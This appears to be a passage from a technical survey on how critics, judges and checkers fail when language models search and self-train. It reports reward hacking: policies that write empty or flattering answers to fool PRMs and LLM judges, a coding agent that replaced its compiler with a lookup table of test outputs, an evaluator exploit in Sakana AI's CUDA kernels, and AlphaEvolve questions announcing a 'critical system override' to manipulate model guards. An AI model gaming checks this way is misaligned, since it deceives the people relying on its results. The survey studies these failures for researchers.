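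Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one rollout to the next. If the critic overrates a wrong method, it overrates every rollout that uses that method. If half the variance of the error is common to all rollouts from a step, averaging four rollouts reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.79, and even an unlimited number reduces it only to 0.71. Averaging also helps less in searches over text, which visit most nodes only a few times.

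Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove that averaging can make decisions worse as a search grows. They use a family of artificial two-player games in which every position is either won or lost and a single mistake loses the game. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the two averages become hard to tell apart, even if the critic evaluates every position perfectly. The proof requires an exploration constant large enough to spread visits almost evenly. For a search of 100 nodes, that constant is about 330, whereas typical values are near 1. The result therefore shows a danger of too much exploration in a setting with an opponent, and is not a reason to prefer greedy search when searching over text.

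### Making search less sensitive to errors

A simple remedy is to choose prefixes partly at random. Yu and colleagues gave each candidate a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. With T = 10, the choice is almost random, since a candidate with a score of 1 is only 11% more likely to be drawn first than one with a score of 0. Yet on MATH, this method kept at least one viable prefix 6.1 percentage points more often than taking the candidates the critic scored highest. On problems of a difficulty absent from the training data, the improvement was 11.2 points. These figures describe single selections of 8 candidates from 64, and Yu and colleagues do not report how much the final answers improve.

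*Maximin search*, from Joo and Klabjan, keeps the critic's scores but avoids betting on many similar prefixes. It chooses the set of m prefixes with the highest value of

sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs)

The second sum counts each prefix's pairing with itself once and each pair of different prefixes twice. Similarities run from 0 to 1, and B sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose B = 0.5 and the search has to keep two prefixes. Two nearly identical prefixes with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 get 1.79 − 0.5 · √4 = 0.79. Two unrelated ones with scores of 0.90 and 0.70 get 1.60 − 0.5 · √2 = 0.89, so the search keeps the second pair. If the critic has overrated one prefix in this pair, it has probably not overrated the other for the same reason.

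Besides encouraging variety, the formula accounts for the critic's errors. If the critic makes similar errors on similar prefixes, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain. Maximin search therefore maximises the guaranteed part of the score, hence its name. In practice, B is estimated from how much the critic's scores vary within each answer, so the guarantee is only approximate.

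Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four sets of problems with 16 and 64 parallel answers. They report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, with almost no extra running time. These percentages are relative, so small gains on hard tests raise the average a lot. A rise from 4.4% to 8.9% on AIME 2024 counts as an improvement of about 100%. In percentage points, the changes range from −0.2 to +7.8 and average about 2. The average relative gains calculated from the results table are also only 3% to 28%, depending on the model and the number of answers. Some of the table's AIME 2024 scores differ from those in the text.

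Maximin search does better against best-of-N, matching or beating it in all 16 comparisons, while ordinary PRM-guided search often falls behind. Its lead on 500 MATH problems is between 0.4 and 4.4 points. When Joo and Klabjan added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores, the accuracy of maximin search on 100 problems fell by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 12.7% for ordinary PRM-guided search.

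Khalaf and colleagues address over-optimisation in best-of-N with a program called HedgeTune, which finds how hard to select before true quality begins to fall. It can set the number of answers n or adjust *soft best-of-n*, which draws one of n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which score and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers selected. True quality rises as λ increases to that point, then falls.

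In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the critic ranked answers correctly except in the top 5% of scores, where it reversed their order. Soft best-of-n with the right λ then earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained critics, HedgeTune also found the point of highest quality whenever quality rose and then fell. When a critic's higher scores went with lower true quality from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the critic.

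HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers to find the peak. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these once from a stronger but more expensive judge. The right setting depends on both the critic and the policy, so a self-improvement loop would need a new sample whenever training changes either. The method also assumes a single peak. Because it sets the strength of selection among finished answers, it cannot recover a viable prefix that a tree search has already discarded.

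## What happens when the model trains on a critic's mistakes

A search with a fixed model and a fixed critic makes mistakes at the same rate however often it runs. Suppose a false argument occurs in one answer in a thousand and always gets the critic's top score. Best-of-16 then returns it 1.6% of the time. A self-improvement loop changes this rate because it trains the model on the answers the search returns. If the model learns to copy those answers exactly, 1.6% of its own answers contain the false argument after the first round, and the next search returns it 23% of the time. After the third round, 98% of the model's answers contain it.

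In general, if a flaw with the critic's top score starts out in a share q of the answers, then after k rounds of best-of-N

share of answers with the flaw = 1 − (1 − q)^(N^k)

Three rounds of best-of-16 therefore select as strongly as a single choice among 4,096 answers. Good methods spread the same way, which is why the loop is attractive. The example exaggerates the speed, because real training copies the chosen answers less faithfully and few flaws always get the top score. But a flaw in the critic that affects few of the original model's answers can still come to affect most of the later ones. Getting a high score through such a flaw, without doing the task, is called *reward exploitation* or reward hacking.

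### How many wrong answers pass the filter

Suppose a critic that filters the training data, as AlphaLLM's ORM does, passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a share p of the answers is right, then

wrong share of the training data = 0.2(1 − p) / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

| Right answers among 100 | Right ones kept | Wrong ones kept | Wrong share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 13% |
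| 40 | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| 20 | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 67% |

The critic is equally good in every row. A loop that moves on to harder synthetic prompts as the model improves can therefore fill up with wrong examples even if the critic doesn't change. When only 20 answers in 100 are right, the critic would have to pass about 3% of wrong answers, instead of 20%, to keep the wrong share of the data at 13%. But it would probably pass more of them on harder problems, where critics find mistakes less reliably. If it passed 40% of wrong answers, with still only 20 in 100 right, wrong answers would make up 64% of the data.

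The filter still improves the mixture. In the third row, 53% of the kept answers are right, compared with 20% of all answers. But a second check by the same critic would remove few of the remaining wrong answers. Search makes the problem worse on prompts the model cannot solve. If the model writes ten wrong answers and the critic judges each independently, at least one passes 89% of the time. A comparison with a known answer would have rejected all ten and left the prompt out of the training data.

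### When wrong examples cancel out

Training on a wrong example does not necessarily do much harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one. It compared the resulting change in the model's weights with the change that would have resulted from scoring the same answers against known correct ones. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two changes pointed in the same direction, as far as the data could show, although some of the majority answers were wrong.

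The explanation is that one update adds up the changes from many prompts. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes add up to only about 10 units. If they all push the same way, they add up to 100. Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting known labels on purpose, either at random or by a rule that failed the longest right answers and passed the shortest wrong ones. They measured agreement with the correct update by the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones:

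| Labels changed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates above 1. Random errors make the update smaller without changing its direction, but the same number of errors with a common cause can reverse it.

The 47% in the filter calculation is therefore less alarming if the wrong answers have nothing in common. But a critic's mistakes usually have something in common, because the critic learned general features of good answers and applies them to every prompt. A ready-made reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested had a cosine of 0.98. This deviation is small for one update, but training can follow it for hundreds of updates.

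Even training on the majority vote did not work as well as training on known answers over a whole run. After 20 updates of Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers on 500 MATH problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on known answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive updates were slightly correlated, so they add up somewhat faster than independent errors would.

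### Training on step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K. They then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty. When they credited each step with the sum of all scores from that step on, as is standard, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average over five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

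The model had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. Suppose an answer consists of three planning steps with scores of 0.9 each, a wrong calculation with −0.5 and a wrong conclusion with −0.2. The first step gets a credit of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.0, and the wrong calculation gets −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. Training makes the planning more probable and the attempt at a solution less probable, even though the answer failed. More planning steps would raise the first step's credit further.

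As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues score a solution by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In the example, the first four steps all get −0.5. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, however well they score. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that gives low scores much greater weight. With this change, the model improved to an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers. On MATH, it also reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the updates, which is why step scores remain attractive.

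The remedy only delayed the failure. At update 270, the PRM's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and a failure of this kind occurred in every run that used only the PRM. The model now wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM of this type scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening does not reflect whether that opening is the entire answer. An answer without any mathematics also has no weak step to lower its score.

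Later work has found the same problem with other critics. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated these reward set-ups in 2026, in some runs the model exploited a PRM so quickly that no usable model was left to evaluate. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with two published PRMs as rewards, scoring each answer by its weakest step. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, one of the better ones on ProcessBench, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

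Training with the other critic, Skywork's PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, made the model write long, elaborate and wrong solutions. The critic's average score for them rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what raised the score, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model attempt problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so wording alone accounted for 43% of the gain from training.

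They also searched for meaningless strings of tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the score that Skywork's small critic gave on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but it did not raise the scores that Qwen's PRM gave. Qwen's PRM had nevertheless failed the most completely in training, so a critic's resistance to this attack is a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training.

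The damage in this experiment is hard to compare with Cheng and colleagues' results. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no AIME problems, which are at the bottom of the filter table, so its accuracy had little room to fall and even a perfect critic would have found few right answers to reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a less extreme case, in which a model learns to act in an environment. With a critic trained on 10,000 rollouts, the score on validation data kept rising while the success rate peaked and then declined. Two of the suspected causes are too little training data for the critic and a policy that has moved too far from the answers the critic was trained on.

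### Training on the model's own majority

A majority vote needs no trained critic, but a model can exploit it too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority. They trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competition problems. Training this way on MATH or old AIME problems worked about as well as training on known answers, and at its best the method roughly doubled the starting accuracy.

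On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. With training on known answers, accuracy continued to improve. When accuracy collapsed, the majority reward jumped, as did the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the original model. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1 in the box for the final result. All 32 answers then agreed, so the reward was perfect. Training on MATH for more than two passes over the data led to a similar collapse.

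*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given prompt towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This explains why wrong majority answers become fixed, but not why the model collapses to one answer for all prompts. If every prompt settled on its original majority answer, accuracy would match that of the original majority vote, which is higher than that of individual answers. The collapse occurs because all prompts share one set of weights, and one answer is easier to learn than thousands of separate ones.

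How far the damage spreads seems to vary. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports models that insert the same wrong result everywhere, but their reasoning before it stays largely orderly, and their scores on programming and general knowledge hardly change. Rewards for the model's own confidence do more damage, because they concentrate probability on a few tokens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares majority-vote and confidence rewards in several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, the majority-vote reward remained stable only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Even with that model, training on the confidence reward collapsed after about 200 updates.

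### Judges that pass empty answers

Where answers take many forms, a language model often judges them by comparing them with a reference answer. Even with the reference answer, the judge can still mark wrong answers as correct. In a training run by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the policy learned to write only openings such as "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked as correct. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

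They then gave contentless answers to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from many subjects, in percent:

| Answer | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 76.8 | 49.7 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| A colon | 77.2 | 49.2 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0 | 67.0 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| "Solution" | 69.6 | 69.2 | 22.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

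These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest already did much better. Size alone does not help, since Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model accepted "Thought process:" only 11.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduces the problem considerably, possibly because a large judge that sees the question solves it and then credits the empty answer with its own solution.

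Their main remedy was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted none of the contentless answers in the table and agreed with human judgements as closely as before. None of the tested phrases occurred in the added data, so the judge had not simply memorised them. Still, a policy that tries new phrases throughout training would be a harder test than these ten fixed ones. In experiments with three known exploits, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that blocking two of them made the model concentrate on the third.

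### How much carries over to tree search

The experiments in this section all sampled complete answers rather than using tree search. They updated the policy after every batch, so a critic's error could affect training hundreds of times. AlphaLLM ran at most two rounds of tree search and rStar-Math ran four. The absence of a collapse in so few rounds is weak evidence of safety, because Cheng and colleagues would have seen no exploitation with weakest-step scoring if they had stopped after 200 updates. Each round may also apply more optimization pressure than a single update, because the search picks one answer from many candidates and training then makes several passes over it.

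Most tree-search loops, including TS-LLM, AlphaMath, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math, guard against a critic's mistakes differently, by training the policy on a solution only if its final answer matches a known one. The critic can still influence which of these solutions the policy trains on, but it cannot add one with a wrong answer.

AlphaLLM and STAIR are more exposed to a critic's mistakes, because learned judgements alone determine what their policies imitate or prefer. STAIR still kept improving on an outside safety test. AlphaLLM ran only one round on MATH, where filtering would have been hardest, so the error feedback that the calculation predicts would have had little time to appear.

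### Retraining the critic

A fixed critic, like AlphaLLM's, falls behind as the policy changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, therefore update the critic on every batch. Labelling steps each time would cost too much, so their method, PRIME, trains the critic only on whether the final results match known answers. The critic is itself a language model, and its reward for a token is

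β · log (probability under the critic / probability under a fixed reference model)

These token rewards add up to the critic's score for the whole answer. Training raises that score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and the critic has to spread the difference over the tokens. If the critic gives a token twice the reference probability, the token's reward is β · log 2, or about 0.69β. The policy then learns from both the token rewards and the known-answer reward.

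PRIME scored 6.9% higher on hard mathematics problems than training with known-answer rewards alone, and it needed 2.5 times fewer samples. Cui and colleagues call the continual updates key to these gains. But their policy also receives the known-answer reward directly, which would restrain it even if the critic were poor. When Cheng and colleagues evaluated the finished PRIME model on their five tests, it averaged 48.9%, about the same as their own model trained on a fixed PRM and stopped in time. The two models had different training data, so this does not settle which approach is better. Still, updating the critic probably matters more for how long training can continue than for how high the model scores at first.

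Whether retraining corrects a critic's mistake depends on where the new labels come from. In the earlier example, a false argument spreads from one answer in a thousand to 23% in two rounds. A critic trained on 10,000 of the original answers had about ten examples of the argument, while one trained on 10,000 new answers has about 2,300. If the labels come from known answers, and the argument leads to wrong results, those examples are labeled wrong. The more the policy exploits the flaw, the more evidence the critic gets against it, much as lost games correct a Go program that overrates a position. If the old critic supplies the labels, all 2,300 examples reinforce the mistake, and the new critic will make it with more confidence than the old one.

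When a model trains on its own majority vote, the labels change with the policy and nothing outside corrects them. Shafayat and colleagues instead recorded the original model's majority answers once and used them as labels throughout. Training on DAPO then remained stable and did about as well as the changing vote at its best. The fixed labels contain many errors, but they don't shift to match the policy's answers as it trains.

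Wilson and colleagues reached a less favourable result. Labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model, but delivered far less of the update that known answers would have given. The two findings may be compatible, because Wilson and colleagues examined short runs and Shafayat and colleagues examined hundreds of updates. A frozen judge may produce less learning per update but be safer over a long run. Updating a judge that relies only on the model's own judgments is therefore not a remedy by itself. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* notes that several methods for updating critics also need known answers and a good deal of extra computation.

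### Known answers, limits on drift and early stopping

Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for only 800 of their 8,000 problems and used PRM scores on all 8,000. With weakest-step scoring, training stayed about as stable as when every problem had a known answer, and the model reached an average of 53.3%, the highest in their experiments.

The mixed reward's benefit for stability is better established than its benefit for accuracy. Its lead in average accuracy over the other two methods comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and the others each scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, it averages 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for the PRM alone and 45.3% for known answers alone. With the general model Qwen2.5-7B, however, the mixed reward still leads by at least 2.5 points without AMC23.

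Adding known answers did not prevent collapse when the reward was badly designed. With summed step scores, the mixed reward collapsed at update 25, just as the PRM alone did. With weakest-step scoring but twice the weight on the PRM, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. A temporary correction may not be enough. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a reward for true success stopped a model from using an exploit it had learned, but the model quickly resumed the exploit when the flawed reward was restored. A loop should therefore include known answers in every round, not just the first.

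Another common safeguard limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

β · log (probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

Shafayat and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001. If the model becomes certain to write an answer that the starting model would have written once in a billion attempts, the penalty is about 0.02, while agreeing with the majority gives a reward of 1. With such a small penalty, the model's collapse is unsurprising. Cheng and colleagues used the same coefficient and also saw exploitation. A stronger penalty would discourage collapse more, but it would also hold back useful changes, and neither study tested how strong the penalty should be. The measured drift was more useful as a warning, because it jumped just as accuracy began to fall.

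The evidence for early stopping is better. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time, so the model kept most of what it had gained. The answers to the held-out problems must come from outside the training loop, because the training reward is highest after the collapse and so can't be used to decide when to stop. Stopping also ends any further improvement. Cheng and colleagues likewise report the best saved version of each model, so their 49.3% for the PRM alone already includes the benefit of early stopping.

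Training could continue for longer on easier prompts. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes without a collapse, and it did about as well as one trained with known answers on the whole collection. They could select the easy problems without known answers by keeping those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. This result fits the filter calculation, in which a flawed judge does least harm where the model is usually right. But the reward soon levelled off near 0.9, which left little to learn, and harder prompts would bring back the risk of collapse.

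## What can be exploited when the reward is computed exactly

The failures described so far came from a learned critic, a language model acting as judge, or a vote. One remedy is to use only rewards that a program computes by a fixed rule, as DeepSeek did for reasoning tasks. Such a rule has no random errors for a search to select, and it stays the same as the policy changes.

An exact checker guarantees only that every score follows the rule. If the rule leaves out part of what its author wanted, the highest-scoring answer may not be a good one. The rule for winning at Go captures the aim perfectly, but it applies only to finished games. During the game, learned estimates guide the search, and they can be badly wrong in positions that were rare in training.

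Most of the evidence on incomplete rules comes from systems that don't use Monte Carlo tree search. Some evolve a population of programs, and others have a coding agent revise its own work. Like tree search, they generate candidates, score them and continue from the high-scoring ones. Most leave the model's weights unchanged, so an exploit spoils the result of one search but doesn't carry over to the next.

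### Programs that pass the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can diverge from meeting a specification. In each of their 30 tasks, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) has to build a complete system from a written description. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines, the largest an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification demands such combinations, so a program that fully meets it passes both sets. The measure is

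gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. The researchers combined the agents with three search strategies. AIDE is a tree search that repairs or improves the most promising program so far, or starts a new draft. Linear repeatedly revises one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. OpenAI's Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. For OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, AIDE produced the largest gap, so no strategy was safest for every agent.

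Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but they were still above zero.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an agent can pass every visible test and fail many held-out ones without exploiting anything. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, each feature worked alone but not together with the others. Four programs show the range:

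| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Held-out tests passed (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate features | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| C compiler, an early version by Codex | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| C compiler, the version AIDE selected | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

Codex wrote both compilers in the same search tree. The early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The later version looks up its input in this table and returns the stored output. AIDE selected it because it scored 97, while the early version scored 53. The tests contained no errors and the search worked as intended, but it still replaced a partly working compiler with a useless one.

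Claude's C Compiler shows that human supervision doesn't remove the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under continuous supervision, using a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, and the compiler passes all of them. Because the collection contains only valid programs, the compiler handles those well but accepts many programs it should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Its held-out score is also inflated, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the same collection. It passes about 66% of the others, and with only those counted, the gap is about 31 points instead of 14.5.

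### Whether more search closes the gap

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that a longer search did not reliably reduce the gap, although it should if agents begin with crude programs and gradually make them sound. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose late in the search. The worst gaps persisted and often widened.

The gap between the visible and held-out scores can widen even as a program improves. If a program goes from 40% to 100% on the visible tests and from 30% to 60% on the held-out ones, the gap grows from 10 to 40 points. The gap shows how misleading the visible score is, but only the held-out score shows whether more search did harm. For the lookup table, the held-out score fell from 43% to 0%.

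An appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study by the same group, in which agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. The agents optimised the speed of each program in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it also sped up the training of a complete model. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

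Some of these cases are exploits, such as programs that work only for a narrow set of input sizes. Others may be real improvements that are too small to notice. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast saves only 0.7% of the total. The study therefore shows that the isolated measure is a poor guide to the real aim, but not that agents cheated in three quarters of cases.

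### Sakana AI's fast programs

The best-known exploit of this kind involved the same type of program. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The system searches by evolution, showing language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asking for better ones. It then compares each new kernel's output with a reference program's and measures the kernel's speed. The paper reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched the reference's speed, and speedups of 50 times or more for some operations.

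Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let it avoid the correctness check for some kernels.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such an exploit can work on KernelBench, the collection of tasks that Sakana AI used. KernelBench ran the reference program before the new kernel. A kernel could therefore copy the reference program's result instead of calculating its own, and so produce correct output extremely quickly.

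Some of the tasks were also flawed. One was to compute the mean of softmax(x). The n outputs of softmax always add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/n is therefore correct, which makes the task pointless. Another task was to compute relu(x − 2), which is x − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If all test inputs lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns 0 passes, although it is wrong for every input above 2. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether a kernel is a legitimate shortcut, like the first, or a wrong program, like the second.

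Later in 2025, a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of such flaws. A newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when the contaminated tasks were excluded. A few fake results can produce such a difference. If 197 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the reference and three appear to be 100 times as fast, the average is about 3. The median would hardly change, so the median in the original paper was less misleading than its most spectacular examples.

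Even a formal proof about a kernel guarantees only the property it proves. *KernelArmor* (2026) checks whether kernels use memory and parallel threads safely, and evaluates its checks on 1,370 kernels. Some are safe only under stated preconditions, and the surrounding code often accepts inputs that violate the optimised kernel's assumptions. A kernel that is safe in this sense can also still compute the wrong result.

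### Loopholes in mathematical scores

Exact rewards have loopholes in mathematics too, though it seems a safer field for them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator the user supplies. In these experiments, the programs usually search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes, and each program is scored on the quality of the best object it finds.

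One problem is to determine whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equidistant from it. At first, the evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly placed many points in virtually the same location, according to Terence Tao's blog post on the experiments, *math discovery at scale* (2025). If four points lie within a trillionth of a unit of each other, any distant vertex is almost equally far from all of them. The team then divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, which makes such clusters score badly. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others equidistant from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

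A similar loophole appears when a condition should hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. For example, a check that a function is never negative would pass −sin²(πx) if it tested only whole numbers, where the function is 0, even though the function is negative everywhere in between. In the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor, a shape could cut through a wall at a moment that wasn't checked. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the known best sofa and found a three-dimensional one larger than two earlier candidates.

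In another experiment, the score was exact, but cheap, unreliable language models played the guards in a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors, which hide prizes of 0, 100 and 110 dollars. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about door A. The program that AlphaEvolve writes may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door, and its score is the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would guarantee 110 dollars if the guards followed these rules, but it earned only 83 because the models misunderstood complicated questions.

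Clearer wording raised the average to 94 dollars. Further versions claimed a system error or told the guards to answer as the truthful one. The version that earned the full 110 dollars announced a "critical system override" and suspended the guards' roles. The evaluator added up the prizes correctly every time, but the score eventually measured how well a question could manipulate the guards rather than how well it solved the puzzle.

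Exact scores still produced many useful results. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36. The mathematicians had to put considerable work into evaluators that AlphaEvolve could not exploit. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), on later work with AlphaEvolve, describes designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as one of the mathematician's main tasks.

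### Theorems with the wrong meaning

A proof checker such as Lean, which AlphaProof uses, can't be exploited through limited numerical precision or incomplete testing, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But it checks the formal statement as written, which may not match what its author meant.

Lean defines division by zero to give 0 because this simplifies many proofs. The statement "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a proof with x = 0. A translator who forgets to exclude zero can therefore turn a false claim into a theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any conclusion follows from them, including an open conjecture. For example, a translator might declare x as a whole number in a problem where x lies strictly between 0 and 1, and no such whole number exists.

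Statements that a translation error has made easier to prove will tend to be overrepresented among a prover's successes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal versions of hard problems are trivial to prove because of such an error, and the prover solves 10% of the correct ones. It proves all 50 faulty statements and 95 correct ones, so 34% of its proofs are of the wrong theorem, although only 5% of the statements are faulty. This resembles the way a search favours answers that a critic overrates, except that here every proof is valid.

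Such proofs do little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they matter when someone claims to have solved a particular problem. People can guard against them by reading the statements, which takes far less work than checking the proofs because a statement may be a few lines long when its proof fills many pages. They also have to check the definitions that the statement relies on, since a familiar symbol can easily have an unfamiliar meaning, as the division sign does in Lean.

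Programs can help with this review. A prover can try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, it has exposed the error, though failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent. Programs can also check statements about particular objects against calculated examples. When AlphaEvolve found new three-dimensional Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction, here over a finite number system), Georgiev and colleagues had another AI system derive a formula for their size. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, and AlphaProof translated one of the proofs into Lean. In four dimensions there was no exact formula and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

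### Beating a superhuman Go program

The rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, using tree search and a neural network much as AlphaZero did. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

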